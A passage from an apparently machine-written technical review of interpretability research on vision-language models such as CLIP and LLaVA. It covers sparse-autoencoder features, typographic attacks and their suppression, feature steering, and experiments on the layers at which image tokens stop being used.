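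The evidence doesn't establish where models use these concepts. Henry published seven predictions in advance, and none was confirmed. One of them, that removing a concept would work best in the middle of its region, failed. In the first version of the paper, from May 2026, Henry counted one prediction as supported and another as partly supported, but he withdrew both verdicts in the August version. Removing a concept's direction reduces the separation between the groups, but at the edited layer this is guaranteed, because the direction is the difference between the groups' averages. In a small follow-up test, removal at the peaks had no more effect on the models' next-word predictions than removal at matched control layers.

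## Written words that mislead an image classifier

These tests are simplest to try on a model with no language model attached, such as CLIP, which supplies LLaVA with its image vectors and can also classify pictures by itself. If someone writes "Goose" across a photograph of a cat, CLIP may classify the cat as a goose. Researchers call this a typographic attack. The example comes from *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026).

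To classify a picture, the user puts each class name into a template, such as "A photo of a tabby cat". CLIP then picks the sentence whose vector *t* is most similar to the picture's vector *v*:

similarity = (v · t) / (‖v‖ ‖t‖)

The image's vector comes from the CLS position, which collects information from the patches layer by layer. Training on captions rewards reading text in images as well as recognising objects, and the formula has no term that distinguishes a picture of a goose from a picture of the word "goose".

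### Suppressing the features that respond to text

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on the residual stream after each of the 12 layers of a small CLIP encoder. Each dictionary has 49,152 features for vectors of 768 coordinates. To find the features that respond to written words, they took a set of photographs from 100 ImageNet classes and made a copy with a word pasted onto every picture. They kept feature *j* if

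(average activation with the word) − (average activation without it) > τ

With τ set to 1, they then added any feature whose direction had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with one already chosen. This gave 495 features, about 1% of the dictionary. They set these to zero at the last layer and tested CLIP on three sets of pictures containing misleading words. They compared this with Defense-Prefix, an earlier method that leaves the image encoder unchanged and inserts a learned token before the class name in the caption.

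| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Set by Materzyńska and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| Features set to zero | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell by 0.7 percentage points. The ablation therefore removes something that CLIP uses when it misclassifies pictures with misleading text, and does little other damage. As a defence, it performs about as well as Defense-Prefix, scoring one point higher on PAINT and lower on the other two datasets.

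Because this experiment covered only the last layer, it doesn't show at which layer information about the word enters CLS. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on CLS at every layer of five CLIP models of different sizes, one to predict the object and one to predict the pasted word. Accuracy for the object rose gradually with depth, while accuracy for the word stayed low through the early layers, rose sharply in the second half and ended above 99%.

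Hufe and colleagues traced the jump to a few attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention step. In these heads, CLS attends unusually strongly to the patches with text. Zeroing what the selected heads add to CLS raised accuracy on the ImageNet pictures with pasted words by up to 22.06% and lowered it on clean ones by less than 1%. They never selected more than 10.1% of a model's heads. They also adjusted the attention directly. The attack became stronger when these heads attended more to the patches and weaker when CLS attended more to itself. This is better evidence than the probes alone because it shows that the word affects the classification through these heads.

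A dictionary for a whole layer mixes the output of all its attention heads. Liu and colleagues gave each head its own encoder and found heads whose features respond mostly to printed words. Shifting those heads' attention from the image patches to the CLS token improved accuracy under attack by up to 46.9% across five CLIP models and four benchmarks, and reduced general image classification accuracy by at most 1%. A refined version shifts a head's attention only when its output is unusually large compared with its output on pictures without text.

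### Blond hair, bird backgrounds and the choice of layer

Joseph and colleagues applied the same selection rule to two tasks in which a classifier can rely on the wrong cue. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, CLIP classifies people as male or female, and the misleading cue is hair colour. In Waterbirds, it separates water birds from land birds, and the misleading cue is the background of water or land onto which the dataset's makers pasted each bird. The usual measure of a classifier on these tasks is its accuracy on the group it classifies worst, such as water birds on land.

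They chose τ on a validation set using two rules. Under the strict rule, they looked for the best overall and worst-group accuracy together. Under the relaxed rule, they let the other groups lose up to 4% accuracy if the worst group gained. The best test-set results are below, with layers numbered from 0 to 11.

| Task | Worst group before | Strict rule | Relaxed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 77.78% | 81.11% (layers 7 and 8) | 86.67% (layer 9) |
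| Waterbirds | 22.43% | 24.61% (layer 2) | 36.6% (layer 5) |

Joseph and colleagues conclude that the middle layers work best. They hypothesize that a diffuse cue, such as a background of water, is easiest to isolate early, before later layers mix it with other information, while a local cue, such as blond hair, may only separate cleanly in later layers. They didn't test this hypothesis.

The CelebA evidence is weaker than the percentages make it look. Every worst-group score is a multiple of 1/180, so the group probably contains 180 pictures. If so, the strict rule raised the number of correct answers from 140 to 146 at the middle layers and to 145 at the last layer, a difference of one picture. The researchers also trained several dictionaries per layer and reported the best, which favours lucky results. The relaxed rule gives a clearer difference, with 156 correct at layer 9 and at most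 151 outside layers 7 to 9. On Waterbirds, the relaxed rule reached only 23.83% at the last layer, far below the 36.6% at layer 5. The best depth seems to depend on the concept, and the last layer seems a poor default. These findings don't cover typographic attacks, for which the researchers tried no other layer.

Removing random features left the scores almost unchanged, but this is a weak control because only 300 to 700 of the 49,152 features are active on a typical patch. Removing CLIP's own neurons by the same selection rule is a more useful comparison. Under the strict rule, it gave no improvement on Waterbirds and almost none on CelebA.

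### How many features can steer CLIP

Suppressing a group of features is easier than finding one that controls the output. Joseph and colleagues measured how much a single feature controls the output by setting it to 150 on every patch, beyond which the output stopped changing. They compared CLIP's probabilities over a vocabulary of 5,000 words before and after, and summed the squared changes to get a score. If a feature moves nearly all the probability equally onto *n* words, its score is about 1/*n*. They called a feature steerable if it scored above 0.10, which corresponds to moving the probability onto fewer than about ten words.

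Of 12,000 features sampled from the last layer, 1,322 (11%) passed. About 100 of these, including a "dragon" feature, moved all the probability to one word. An "apache" feature spread its effect over words such as "aircraft", "aviation" and "rescue". Across the deeper layers, 10 to 15% of features were steerable.

CLIP's own neurons were steerable at a similar rate, but the dictionary has 64 times as many units. In a sample of a quarter of the features and a quarter of the neurons, the features could steer towards about 550 of the 5,000 words and the neurons towards about 50. Much of that advantage comes from the dictionary's size. The 85 to 90% of features that weren't steerable may still be useful, since some may act only in combination or represent something the vocabulary has no word for.

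### One encoder feature inside LLaVA

A change in CLIP can also alter what LLaVA's language model writes. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, tested this in work for the NeurIPS conference. They first needed a way to pick features that respond to a single concept, so they defined a monosemanticity score. For each pair of pictures *n* and *m*, a separate vision model, DINOv2, supplies a similarity s(n, m). The feature's activations a(n) and a(m), rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, supply the weight:

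MS = Σ a(n)·a(m)·s(n, m) / Σ a(n)·a(m)

Suppose a feature fires at 1 on two parrots and at 0.1 on a lamp. The parrots have a similarity of 0.9 with each other and 0.1 with the lamp. The score is (0.9 + 0.01 + 0.01) / 1.2, or about 0.77. If the feature fired at 1 on the lamp too, the score would drop to 1.1 / 3, or about 0.37.

To check the score against human judgement, 71 people answered 1,000 questions, with three answers collected for each. Each question showed two sets of pictures and asked which was more focused on one thing. The majority answer agreed with the score 82.8% of the time. Agreement was 56.6%, barely above chance, when the two sets' scores differed by less than 0.1, and 100% when they differed by more than 0.8.

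At the layer LLaVA uses, CLIP's best neuron scored 0.01, while the best feature in a dictionary no larger than that layer scored 0.83. Part of that gap probably comes from how the score is calculated. An ordinary neuron is moderately active on almost every picture, so its score is close to the average similarity of random pictures, whereas a sparse feature is inactive on most pictures. Some features with a clear meaning also score low. Liu and colleagues found that features for printed words fire on pictures that look nothing alike, and they used low visual similarity to help find these features.

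For the steering test, Pach and colleagues inserted a dictionary of 65,536 features between CLIP and the rest of LLaVA-1.5-7B. They set one feature to a fixed value at every image token and left the language model unchanged. They gave the model a blank white image and asked for a short love poem. As they raised a "pencil" feature, the poem first took on a pencil's attributes and then became entirely about pencils. They also pushed a "knife" feature below zero on a photograph of a cutting board. The description first replaced the knives with wooden utensils and then left them out, but still included the strawberries.

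A repeat of the test used 100 features, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The comparison method, difference-in-means, takes the average vector for pictures with a concept and subtracts the average for pictures without it.

| Outcome | One feature | Difference-in-means |
|---|---|---|
| Concept appeared | 48.7% | 53.1% |
| Concept appeared and the answer followed the prompt | 42.4% | 35.8% |
| Concept disappeared | 64.4% | 64.0% |
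| Concept disappeared and unrelated content stayed | 52.5% | 33.3% |

The single feature was no better at changing the concept, but it did less damage to the rest of the answer. *Sparse CLIP* (2026), which trains a CLIP model to be sparse from the start, reports that strongly boosting features can corrupt the language model's output. Steering can also lose detail. In Pach and colleagues' experiments, a "golden retriever" feature could trigger any dog-related answer, perhaps because the language model doesn't distinguish breeds as finely as the encoder. Some features that detected a concept well had no clear effect when used for steering.

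### Naming a feature from a blank image

If steering a feature changes what the language model describes, the description can serve as the feature's name. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) tried this on the vision encoders of two open models, Gemma 3 and InternVL3. They gave each model a white image, added one feature's direction at every position of the encoder and asked the language model to describe the highlighted element.

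They tested each description by giving it to an image generator and checking whether the feature fired more on the generated pictures than on random photographs. A score of 0.5 is chance. On 1,000 features from Gemma 3, steering scored 0.691, while random directions of the same length scored 0.439. The usual method, in which the model describes the feature's top five pictures, scored 0.740. Combining the two methods scored highest, at 0.806.

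The blank image has a clear advantage because it contains no scene for the explainer to describe instead of the feature. For example, the top pictures for a feature for tangled branches may all contain birds. The model's explanation based on such pictures was "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering produced a description of thin, intertwining branches with berries. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features on which the two methods differed most. The usual method described 125 background features as animals when heatmaps marked the active areas of the top pictures, but only 23 when black patches covered everything outside those areas.

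Explanations improved as the language model grew from 4 to 27 billion parameters, but a larger model can also describe more things that aren't there. Given the white image without any steering, the two smaller versions of Gemma described a blank space and the largest described a bird in flight. An explanation therefore depends on the language model as well as on the feature.

### Cues the language model doesn't use

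*VisualScratchpad* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool for finding out why a multimodal model gives a wrong answer. The tool applies a sparse autoencoder to CLIP and weights each feature by the attention from a given word to the patches where the feature fires. Users can see which encoder features lie in the regions the language model attends to, and switch those features off. The paper describes three types of failure in LLaVA-NeXT-8B, with one example of each.

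In the first case, the picture shows a cup on a gloved hand, and the question is whether the cup is on a surface or a hand. The model answered that it was on a surface, even though it attended to the hand, where features for knitted gloves were active. When the researchers changed the question to mention "a hand with a mitten", the model answered correctly. They suggest that the word "hand" and the visual concept of a glove are poorly aligned. The encoder had evidence for the right answer, but the language model didn't use it. But the new wording may have given the answer away, since it describes what is in the picture. Asking the reworded question about a cup on a table would have tested this.

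In the second failure, the reverse of the first, the model relies on a cue it should ignore. When asked whether an elderly person with a walking frame was sitting or standing, it answered "sitting". Features for chairs and sitting were active on the frame. Switching them off changed the answer to "standing", but this took two rounds because related features remained after the first. This is the most convincing of the three cases because the ablation leaves the question unchanged.

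In the third example, they used the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit. The model described a duck while rabbit features were also active. Weakening the duck features and strengthening the rabbit ones changed the answer to "rabbit". Because they made both changes at once, we can't tell whether the rabbit features were strong enough to change the answer by themselves. Three chosen examples can't show how common each failure is. Veikherman and colleagues' estimates, described in the previous section, are better evidence that unused cues are common.

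### Named features and effective features

These examples depend on features that have a recognisable meaning and affect the answer. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, counted how many features do both. They trained a dictionary of 65,536 features on the CLIP layer that feeds LLaVA, following Pach and colleagues' method. To assess interpretability, they compared each feature's activations across many pictures with CLIP's own scores for a list of concepts, and labelled the feature with the best-matching concept. To assess steerability, they boosted the feature on a white image, asked LLaVA for one word and measured how close that word was to the label.

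The first threshold for each score was its average. A second, lower threshold for steerability was the average for CLIP's own neurons.

| Features | Average as cutoff | Lower steerability cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither interpretable nor steerable | 36.26% | 17.86% |
| Interpretable only | 19.87% | 9.58% |
| Steerable only | 25.03% | 43.42% |
| Both | 18.84% | 29.14% |

The shares depend heavily on the cutoff, and a cutoff set at the average always leaves some features below it. But with either cutoff, at least 70% of features fail one of the two tests. Some features may fail the steering test because their labels are wrong, even though steering them has a strong effect.

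The dictionary also lacked many concepts. On two ImageNet-related lists, 27% and 45% of the concepts were not the best match for any feature, although the training pictures came from ImageNet. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore deleted the features with the lowest combined scores, kept about 30,000 and added new ones trained to match concepts from a list. Averaged over two versions of LLaVA and an image generator, interpretability rose by 32.1% and steerability by 14.5%. In LLaVA-1.5, the new features scored slightly lower on steerability than the remaining old ones (0.219 against 0.252), so the gain in steerability came mainly from deleting weak features.

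### Why the encoder can't settle the answer

In CLIP, only a projection and a comparison with the captions follow the encoder's last layer, so removing the text features there affects the classification almost directly. In LLaVA, a language model follows the encoder. The encoder never receives the question, so the choice between "surface" and "hand" must happen in the language model.

Ablating an encoder feature can show that the model's answer depends on it, but not where the model makes the decision. The effect of a feature also depends on what comes after the encoder. Kulkarni and colleagues compared the steerability scores of 1,329 concepts in LLaVA and in UnCLIP, an image generator that also uses CLIP, and found a correlation of only 0.06 between the two systems. The systems use different CLIP models and layers, which probably accounts for some of the mismatch.

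CLIP classifies from CLS, but LLaVA takes its image tokens from the patches. Hufe and colleagues' defence changes what the selected heads write to CLS but not to the patches, so a pasted word could still reach LLaVA. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that their tool doesn't capture how the language model transforms the image tokens. Finding the layer where "surface" overtakes "hand" would require activation patching inside the language model.

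## Image classes in LLaVA-NeXT

Rajaram and colleagues intervened inside the language model to study a simpler question, what kind of object a photograph shows. They used the seven-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-NeXT (also known as LLaVA-1.6), whose language model has 32 layers. They found that the object's class can still be read from the image tokens in late layers, although the model seems to have stopped using those tokens by then. The evidence that it stops using them comes partly from a score that doesn't measure whether the model describes the picture correctly.

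### Five dictionaries

Rajaram and colleagues trained five sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, one each at layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24. They used 1.5 billion tokens from ShareGPT4V, a collection of 1.2 million captioned images, and shuffled image and text tokens together in each batch. Each autoencoder has about 32,000 features, eight times the number of coordinates in the residual stream, and on average about 5 features are active on a token.

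Replacing just the image tokens with rebuilt vectors lowered accuracy only slightly in the earlier splicing test on the visual exams MMMU, MMMU-Pro and A-OKVQA, even though five features seem very few for a patch of a photograph.

The good result for image tokens is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model can answer some exam questions without using much detail from the image. In *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026) measured how much performance four multimodal models lost on various benchmarks without the image. They include MMMU among the benchmarks where a model can rely more on the text. A dictionary could therefore lose much of the visual detail and still do well on MMMU.

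### Reading the class

To test whether the model represents an image's class, Rajaram and colleagues trained linear probes on ImageNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Each probe's input was the average of all the image-token vectors at one layer. The probes did well throughout the model, about as well as classifiers built on vision models trained on unlabeled images.

This result is not very surprising, because CLIP has already encoded most of the class information before the language model starts. *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (Ogata and Nakashima, 2026) trained similar probes on LLaVA-1.5 with 31 classes and found the class highly readable at the input to the first layer. Layers only add to the residual stream, so the class can remain there through the last layer without any layer using it. High probe accuracy at layer 24 is therefore evidence of little more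 than that nothing has erased the class.

### Steering one class towards another

Rajaram and colleagues then steered the model to test whether it uses the class information in its activations. They picked random pairs of ImageNet classes (50 pairs according to the main text, 200 according to the appendix). For each pair, they computed a difference-in-means vector *v* at several layers by subtracting the source class's average activation from the target class's. They showed the model a picture of the source class, added a multiple of *v* to every image token at that layer, and asked questions such as what the image shows or where one would encounter the object. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer for coherence and for how far it had moved towards the target class. Both scores correlated strongly with human judgements.

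The steered descriptions often kept part of the original scene. When the researchers steered a picture of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza", the model described a picnic, which kept the outdoor setting. When they steered a picture of two lions towards "backpack", the model first described two people in lion costumes and then, at a higher strength, two people wearing backpacks. The vector changed what the objects were without changing their number. Activating a single feature can have a similar effect. With a water-related feature active on all image tokens, the model described a cannon on dry land as having a moat.

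Three of the nine questions name the source class, the target class or both, which may lead the model to mention the target even without steering. That may inflate the steering scores, but it shouldn't affect the comparison between layers, because the questions were the same at every layer. Steering worked best in the early to middle layers and weakened after that. It required vectors derived from images, since directions derived from the class names did no better than random ones.

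### Rebuilding a steering vector from 20 features

A steering vector comes from labelled pictures, while a dictionary comes from training without labels. If the dictionary has learned the same classes, a few of its directions should add up to the steering vector. Rajaram and colleagues looked for coefficients *c* such that

v ≈ c₁D₁ + c₂D₂ + … + cₙDₙ

with nearly all of the coefficients equal to zero. An optimiser adjusted the coefficients, along with an on-off switch for each feature, to increase the cosine similarity between the sum and *v* while keeping few switches on. Unlike activations, the coefficients can be negative.

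The toy dictionary from the first section, with "red" (1, 0), "round" (0, 1) and "tomato" (0.6, 0.8), illustrates this. Suppose the steering vector is (−0.4, 0.8). This equals "tomato" minus "red", so two of the three features are enough to express it. The signs of the coefficients show that steering adds "tomato" and removes "red".

In LLaVA-NeXT, fewer than 100 of the 32,000 features were enough to approximate a steering vector well, and approximations with only 20 features steered about as well as the originals. Random vectors were much harder to approximate, so the dictionary is not simply large enough to match any vector with a few features. The model's own neurons worked less well as a dictionary. The chosen features also made sense, since those with positive coefficients fired on pictures of the target class and those with negative coefficients fired on pictures of the source class.

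The dictionary contains the ImageNet classes, usually spread over several features rather than one each. It's less clear that these 20 features are the parts the model itself uses. In the toy example, 0.8 times "round" minus 0.4 times "red" also gives (−0.4, 0.8), and the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either pair. A dictionary with eight times more directions than coordinates allows many such alternatives, so another run of the optimiser might find a different good combination.

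Rajaram and colleagues also made adversarial images, which contain small changes computed to push the model towards a wrong class. The resulting change in the internal vectors usually involved hundreds of features, and those that changed most appeared to be random, although the researchers had hoped to see the wrong class's features switch on. The attacks were brittle and seldom worked when the prompt changed, so this was a side experiment rather than a systematic test. Still, someone watching only the named features could miss the cause of a wrong answer.

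### Erasing the image tokens

Rajaram and colleagues suspected that steering weakens with depth because late layers no longer use the image tokens. To test this, they set the vectors at all image tokens to zero at one layer and let the model continue. This was catastrophic in early layers, but the damage fell steeply with depth, and erasure after layer 12 had a negligible effect on the coherence of the output. They took this as a well-defined point by which information has passed from the image tokens to the text tokens.

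However, coherence measures how well an answer reads, and the people who checked this score had to choose the more grammatical of two answers. If a model were given a photo of hay bales and wrote "The image shows a dog asleep on a sofa", its answer would still be coherent. The erasure therefore shows that the model can write fluently without its image tokens after layer 12, but not that it still describes the right picture.

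The early part of the curve is odd for the same reason. A language model can produce grammatical English without a picture, so if the erasure had only removed information, we would expect fluent descriptions of the wrong thing. Instead, the output became incoherent, which suggests that hundreds of zero vectors disrupt the early layers in some other way. Layer 12 may just be where that disruption ends. A better test would replace the image tokens with an average vector, as Neo and colleagues did, and check whether the answer still names the right class.

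The steering curve is better evidence because the steering score measures content. If late layers read the class from the image tokens, changing the class in those tokens should change the description, but the effect shrinks with depth. This may be because residual-stream vectors tend to grow with depth, so an addition of the same size matters less in a later layer. Rajaram and colleagues tried several strengths, which helps, but they describe the decline for interventions of equal magnitude. The steering vectors also carry only the class, so the experiment doesn't show whether late layers still use the image tokens for smaller details, such as the words on a sign.

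LLaVA-NeXT most likely extracts the image's class from its image tokens in the first half of the network. It is still unclear exactly which layer this happens in, and what happens to other details of the image.

If that interpretation is right, it also weakens the splicing test. Three of the five dictionaries belong to layers 16, 20 and 24, where the model would no longer be using the image tokens, so even a poor replacement would lower accuracy only slightly.

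### Erasure scored on answers and captions

Chowdhury, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) later repeated the erasure with scores that depend on content. In *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision–Language Models*, they wanted to save computing time in several models, including the one that Rajaram and colleagues studied. In selected layers, they replaced the outputs of the attention and feed-forward matrices at the image tokens with fixed averages, so the text tokens could read only an average picture in those layers. They selected the layers by starting from each end of the network and adding more as long as accuracy on 100 validation questions fell by no more than 3%.

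The selected layers were at the beginning and end of the model, while changes to the middle layers did much more harm. With all the selected layers replaced, LLaVA-NeXT-7B kept 93.8% of its average accuracy on the full tests, but the losses varied widely between tests. Accuracy on AI2D, which asks about diagrams, went from 64.2% to 64.1%. On TextVQA, which requires reading text in photographs, it fell from 60.1% to 52.4%, and on CV-Bench, a test centred on vision, from 59.8% to 50.6%. A layer can therefore seem dispensable on 100 questions but matter on the full test. Because the method replaces early and late layers together, these results don't show which of the two caused the losses.

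For short answers, image tokens seem safe to remove in the last layers. *VisiPruner* (2025) discarded all image tokens from layer 26 onward in a 32-layer model, and accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs, fell only from 61.95% to 61.91%. This cut comes much later than layer 12, so it supports only the weaker claim that the model no longer needs the image tokens in its last layers.

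Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026), in *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, removed every image token after a chosen layer in LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL. The models tolerated fairly early removal when they had to produce a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice answer, but their captions suffered far more. After an early cut, the captions' similarity in meaning to the originals dropped sharply, and it came close to normal only when the image tokens stayed into the later layers. A coherence score would not detect this loss. The study compared the captions with the intact model's captions rather than with the picture, so some of the changed captions may still have been correct.

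Ghosh and colleagues suggest that a single answer needs only one coarse reading of the image, while a caption requires the model to return to the image at every word. This is consistent with another of their experiments, in which LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL wrote a summary, a caption and some reasoning before the final answer. Early cuts damaged the caption most and the summary least.

They also replaced the image tokens at a late layer with copies from an earlier one, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's captions stayed almost the same. Late layers may therefore still depend on the image tokens, even though the processing in between adds little that they use. Skipping this processing and removing the tokens can give different results for the same layer.

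### When other models stop reading the image

To find the important layers, Palacios and colleagues left the image tokens unprocessed over a window of five layers and stopped the text tokens from attending to them there. They averaged performance over six benchmarks and rescaled it so that 1 is the intact model and 0 is a model without access to the image. Performance stayed above 90% when they skipped the first six layers, and skipping windows at the end of the network did no harm.

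Ogata and Nakashima studied models without a separate vision encoder. Gemma 4 12B, from Google, receives image patches after only a light projection, and Chameleon receives discrete image tokens. The researchers showed each model 124 pictures, asked "Is this alive?" and added strong random noise to the image tokens after one layer at a time. Always giving the more common answer would score 64.5%, so accuracy at that level means the noise destroyed the information the model needed to answer. When noise added after a layer no longer lowers accuracy, later layers no longer depend on the image tokens for this question.

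| Study | Model | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palacios and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Skip five layers | Most harmful near layer 8 |
| Palacios and colleagues | InternVL2-8B | Skip five layers | Most harmful near layer 12 |
| Palacios and colleagues | LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B | Skip five layers | Most harmful near layer 16 |
| Ogata and Nakashima | Chameleon | Add noise after one layer | Accuracy recovers across layers 8 to 11 |
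| Ogata and Nakashima | Gemma 4 12B | Add noise after one layer | Accuracy recovers near layer 23 |

The most harmful window marks the middle of the important region and the recovery marks its end, so the two kinds of result aren't interchangeable. Even so, the region's depth clearly varies between models. The boundary in Gemma 4 is sharp. Noise at any layer up to 20 reduced accuracy to 64.5% or below, while noise at layer 24 left it above 95%. Changing the noise strength fourfold didn't move the boundary.

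Gemma 4 has no image encoder, so it has to do the processing that CLIP does for LLaVA, which may explain why it reads the image so late. A probe for the 31 classes scored only 8.4% at the input and peaked at 95.5% at layer 21. Chameleon's tokens are also poorly readable at the input, but its probe peaks at layer 8, so the lack of an encoder doesn't determine the depth by itself. In both models, the class becomes most readable shortly before the model stops needing the image tokens, whereas in LLaVA-NeXT it is readable from the start. The best probe layer is therefore a useful hint about when the model stops needing the image tokens in some designs, but nearly useless in others. This all concerns one yes-or-no question, and the caption results suggest that a full description might keep the image tokens in use for longer.

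In a second experiment, Palacios and colleagues stopped the text tokens from attending to the image tokens but let the image tokens continue as usual. In LLaVA-1.5, this hurt performance at the same depths as skipping layers did. In LLaVA-OneVision, blocking attention at layers 6 to 12 had no effect, but skipping those layers seriously hurt performance. LLaVA-OneVision evidently processes the image for several layers before the text tokens use it.

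Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, approached the same question through information theory, using LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B. At each layer, they averaged the image tokens into one vector and the question tokens into another, and estimated how much each tells us about the answer. They split the total into four parts:

total = R + V + L + S

Here *R* is information that both vectors contain, *V* is available only from the image tokens, *L* only from the question tokens, and *S* only from the two together. *V* peaked at the first or second layer and then declined. *L* rose sharply from about layer 18 or 19 and made up about 82% of the total at the end. This is consistent with evidence moving from image tokens to text tokens.

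The image tokens as a whole contain R + V, and how much of it remains depends on the task. At the last layer of LLaVA-1.5, R + V was 13.05 of 31.99 bits for questions about an object's category, but only 0.63 of 20.11 bits for questions about relations between objects. The first figure fits what Rajaram and colleagues found, since an object's category is close to an ImageNet class and is still readable at the last layer.

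These values can't be literal amounts of information, because an average total of 22 bits about a discrete answer would require more than four million equally likely answers. Wu and colleagues also advise against relying on the absolute values. They state that *S* stays below 2%, but their figures give an average of 1.28 of 22.28 bits, or nearly 6%. Their one intervention blocked the path from image to question in all 32 layers at once, so it can't show at which depth the path matters.

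None of these 2026 studies used a sparse autoencoder, and neither did Rajaram and colleagues for their erasure and steering curve. The case for an early handover in LLaVA-NeXT therefore doesn't depend on the quality of Rajaram and colleagues' dictionaries. None of the studies copied states between runs with different answers, either. They show when changes to the image tokens stop mattering, which is only part of what we need to find where the answer is determined.

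### Steering depth by kind of concept

ImageNet classes are nearly all concrete things. In *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026) compared four kinds of concept in six models, again without a sparse autoencoder. For each concept, they took 100 pairs of images, one with the concept and one without, and averaged the difference between the vectors at the last token of the prompt. They added the result to the residual stream at one layer at a time and recorded, for each sample, the layer at which the output came closest in meaning to the concept. The table shows the results for Gemma 3, an earlier Google model. The success rate is the share of answers at the best layer that expressed the concept.

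| Kind of concept | Examples | Best layers | Success rate, 4B model | Success rate, 27B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Cat, apple | Two peaks, at layers 19 and 33 | 59.6% | 63.9% |
| Visual style | Cartoon, Picasso | Spread across the network | 15.4% | 20.0% |
| Emotion | Happiness, disgust | Middle | 90.0% | 87.3% |
| Abstract concept | Justice, danger | Late | 30.4% | 36.0% |

The late peaks are consistent with the weakening that Rajaram and colleagues saw. Rajaram and colleagues steered the image tokens, which later layers may not use, whereas Deng and colleagues worked with vectors from the position that produces the next word. Near the output, such a vector can raise the probability of the concept's own word almost directly, so success there is weak evidence of where the model recognised the concept in a picture.

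Deng and colleagues investigated why some entities work best at layer 19 and others at layer 33. The effect faded after the middle layers in the first group and stayed high to the end in the second. The groups didn't differ in the meanings of their words or in their concept vectors. The researchers suggest that the model discards some entities once it has recognised them and keeps refining others, but they didn't test this.

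The differences between the four kinds may also come partly from the images and prompts. For an entity, the paired images were nearly identical, because an editor had removed a single object. For an abstract concept, they were unrelated photographs that illustrated opposite words, such as "peace" and "war". The model also had to describe the image concisely for entities, but describe its "deep meaning" for abstract concepts. Asking about deep meaning might well shift the best layer on its own, and using one prompt for all four kinds would have shown whether it did.

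The two sizes of Gemma 3 had similar patterns, but the Qwen and LLaVA-OneVision models had different ones. A layer that works well for steering emotions in Gemma 3 could therefore work poorly in another model family, even for the same emotions.

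## Reading images with features learned from text

The steering vectors in the previous section came from models' responses to images. Text would be a more convenient source, because researchers have already trained and labelled large dictionaries for several language models. But a dictionary trained on text can describe a photograph of a dog only if the photograph and the word "dog" activate the same feature.

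In 2024, Anthropic found features that respond to both text and images. Its researchers had trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, using text alone. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes a feature that activates on both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Anthropic, features for cities, people and other entities also respond to both images and names, in many languages. These examples show that a large model can have shared features in its middle layer, but not how common such features are or whether other layers and other models have them. Claude had learned from images as well as text, which may explain why it has shared features.

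### A language model that never trained on images

In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) ruled out that explanation for a smaller model. They joined a frozen CLIP encoder to a frozen Gemma 2, a Google language model with two billion parameters and 26 layers, and trained only a linear adapter between them. The combined model can answer questions about pictures, though less well than LLaVA 1.5 (39.6% against 62.0% on GQA). Because Gemma's weights never changed, the researchers could apply existing text dictionaries for each of its layers to the 256 image tokens.

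The researchers took three measurements at every layer. The first two were reconstruction error and sparsity, the share of the dictionary's features that fire on a token. If a text dictionary suits image tokens, both should be about as low as they are for text, so the researchers also ran prompts with a written version of the answer in place of the image. Third, they checked whether the features made sense. They discarded features that fire on too many inputs, took the three strongest that remained, and asked GPT-4o whether any of their descriptions strongly matched something in the picture.

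In the early layers, the error was high and too many features fired. Both fell in deeper layers, while the match rate rose steeply. All three measures converged around layer 18. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that image vectors match the language model's features only in the middle to late layers.

The early layers can encode the dog even where the error is high. The adapter only applies a linear map to CLIP's vectors, so a linear probe could probably still read the class from its output, as Ogata and Nakashima found in LLaVA-1.5. The information is in directions that the text features don't cover. Part of the error may also come from the length of the image-token vectors, which the measure doesn't adjust for. The match rate doesn't have this problem, but it is lenient, because only one of the three descriptions has to fit. A good control would be to show GPT-4o the descriptions with the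 wrong picture.

### When the delay disappears

A paper from May 2026, *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, argues that this delay is not universal. It uses the same training set-up with more encoders and language models. The delay appeared again in both the two- and nine-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, but in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B the image tokens never came to match the text features. The error stayed high, too many features fired and the match rate stayed low at every layer.

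The paper then introduces a training method, VISTA, that removes the delay. It adds a second term to the adapter's loss:

L = L_answer + average over layers *l* of ‖SAE_l(e_l) − e_l‖²

Here L_answer is the usual loss for predicting the answer, e_l is an image token's vector at layer *l*, and SAE_l(e_l) is the text dictionary's reconstruction of that vector. The second term applies to the first five layers. With this term, image tokens matched text tokens in reconstruction error and sparsity from the first layer, in both Llama and Gemma.

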